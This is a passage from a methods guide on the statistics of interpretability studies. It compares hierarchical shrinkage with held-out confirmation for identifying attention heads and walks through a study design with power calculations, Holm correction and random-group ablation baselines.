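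They also simulated eight schools whose true effects differed slightly, and compared every pair. Ordinary uncorrected analysis found at least one significant difference in 47% of simulations, compared with 5% for the hierarchical model. Of the significant differences, 63% had the right sign in the ordinary analysis and 89% in the hierarchical one. The hierarchical model's findings were therefore more reliable, but there were far fewer of them.

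The method depends on choosing a suitable distribution for the true effects. In the example where eight of 1,600 heads have an effect of 0.5 standard deviations and the rest have none, the true effects have a variance of about 0.00124. With 50 items, a normal model would shrink an estimate of 0.5 to 0.03, nearly erasing a real effect. A model that allows for many zeros and a few effects of 0.5 would give that head a 72% chance of having a real effect and an estimate of 0.36. Gelman and colleagues accept that effects of exactly zero can make sense in genetics, though they consider them unlikely in social science. They also warn that the simple model assumes there is no advance reason to expect a larger effect in one group than in another. Researchers who expect larger effects in late layers should therefore include the layer in the model.

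Shrinkage can't remove an error that all the estimates share. If every estimate includes a generic effect on the model's confidence, the mean they are shrunk toward includes it too. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) makes the same point about shared errors when combining results from different kinds of study.

Testing heads on held-out prompts requires no assumption about how effects are distributed across heads, and it works even when the researcher chose the heads informally, for instance by looking at plots. If the held-out prompts come from new templates, the test can also show whether the effect extends beyond the original wording, which shrinkage cannot do. However, holding out half the prompts raises each standard error by 41%, whereas shrinkage uses every prompt for every head. A researcher can combine the methods by ranking heads on shrunk estimates and then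 testing the top-ranked heads on new prompts.

### A worked design

Suppose a researcher wants to know which of a model's 1,600 attention heads help it identify who received a gift. Each item pairs a sentence about a gift with a similarly worded control that the model completes just as confidently without tracking who received what. Each pair comes from a different template. The per-item effect is the drop in logit difference on the gift sentence minus the drop on the control.

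1. The researcher states the claim. The intact logit difference is 3.6, and a head counts if its mean effect exceeds a twentieth of that, or 0.18. The study should have a good chance of confirming a head with an effect of 0.54.
2. A pilot measures 100 randomly chosen heads on 30 pairs. The researcher takes a value from the high end of their standard deviations, 0.72, for planning. The distance between 0.54 and 0.18 is then 0.5 standard deviations.
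3. Discovery uses 50 new pairs and all 1,600 heads, which takes 160,000 runs because each pair has two sentences. A head with an effect of 0.54 will lie about 5.3 standard errors above zero on average, so it will almost certainly make a list of 40 unless dozens of other heads have effects that large.
4. The researcher writes down the 40 heads, the tests and the rules for excluding prompts. The top eight heads also form a group for a separate test.
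5. Confirmation measures the 40 heads on 100 pairs from new templates, in 8,000 runs. Each head gets a one-sided t-test against 0.18, with Holm's correction for 40 tests. Even at Holm's strictest cutoff, the power for an effect of 0.54 is about 97%. If the true standard deviation is 0.82 instead of 0.72, it is about 90%.
6. The researcher ablates the group of eight on the same 100 pairs, along with 99 random groups that have the same number of heads in each layer. This takes 20,000 runs. If the selected group has a larger effect than all 99, the p-value is 0.01.

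The group tested in the last step must be the one written down before confirmation. Grouping the heads that passed the individual tests would mean using the same 100 pairs to select the group and to test it, as in the comparison of Balogh's four heads with random ones. The researcher should also report the new estimates for all 40 heads, because those that pass are again the ones with favourable errors.

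Suppose a head has an estimated effect of 0.80 in discovery and 0.50 in confirmation. The researcher should report 0.50, because averaging the two would bring back part of the winner's curse. If a head fails confirmation, the researcher can revise the hypothesis and try again, but the next confirmation needs new pairs because the 100 pairs influenced the revision.
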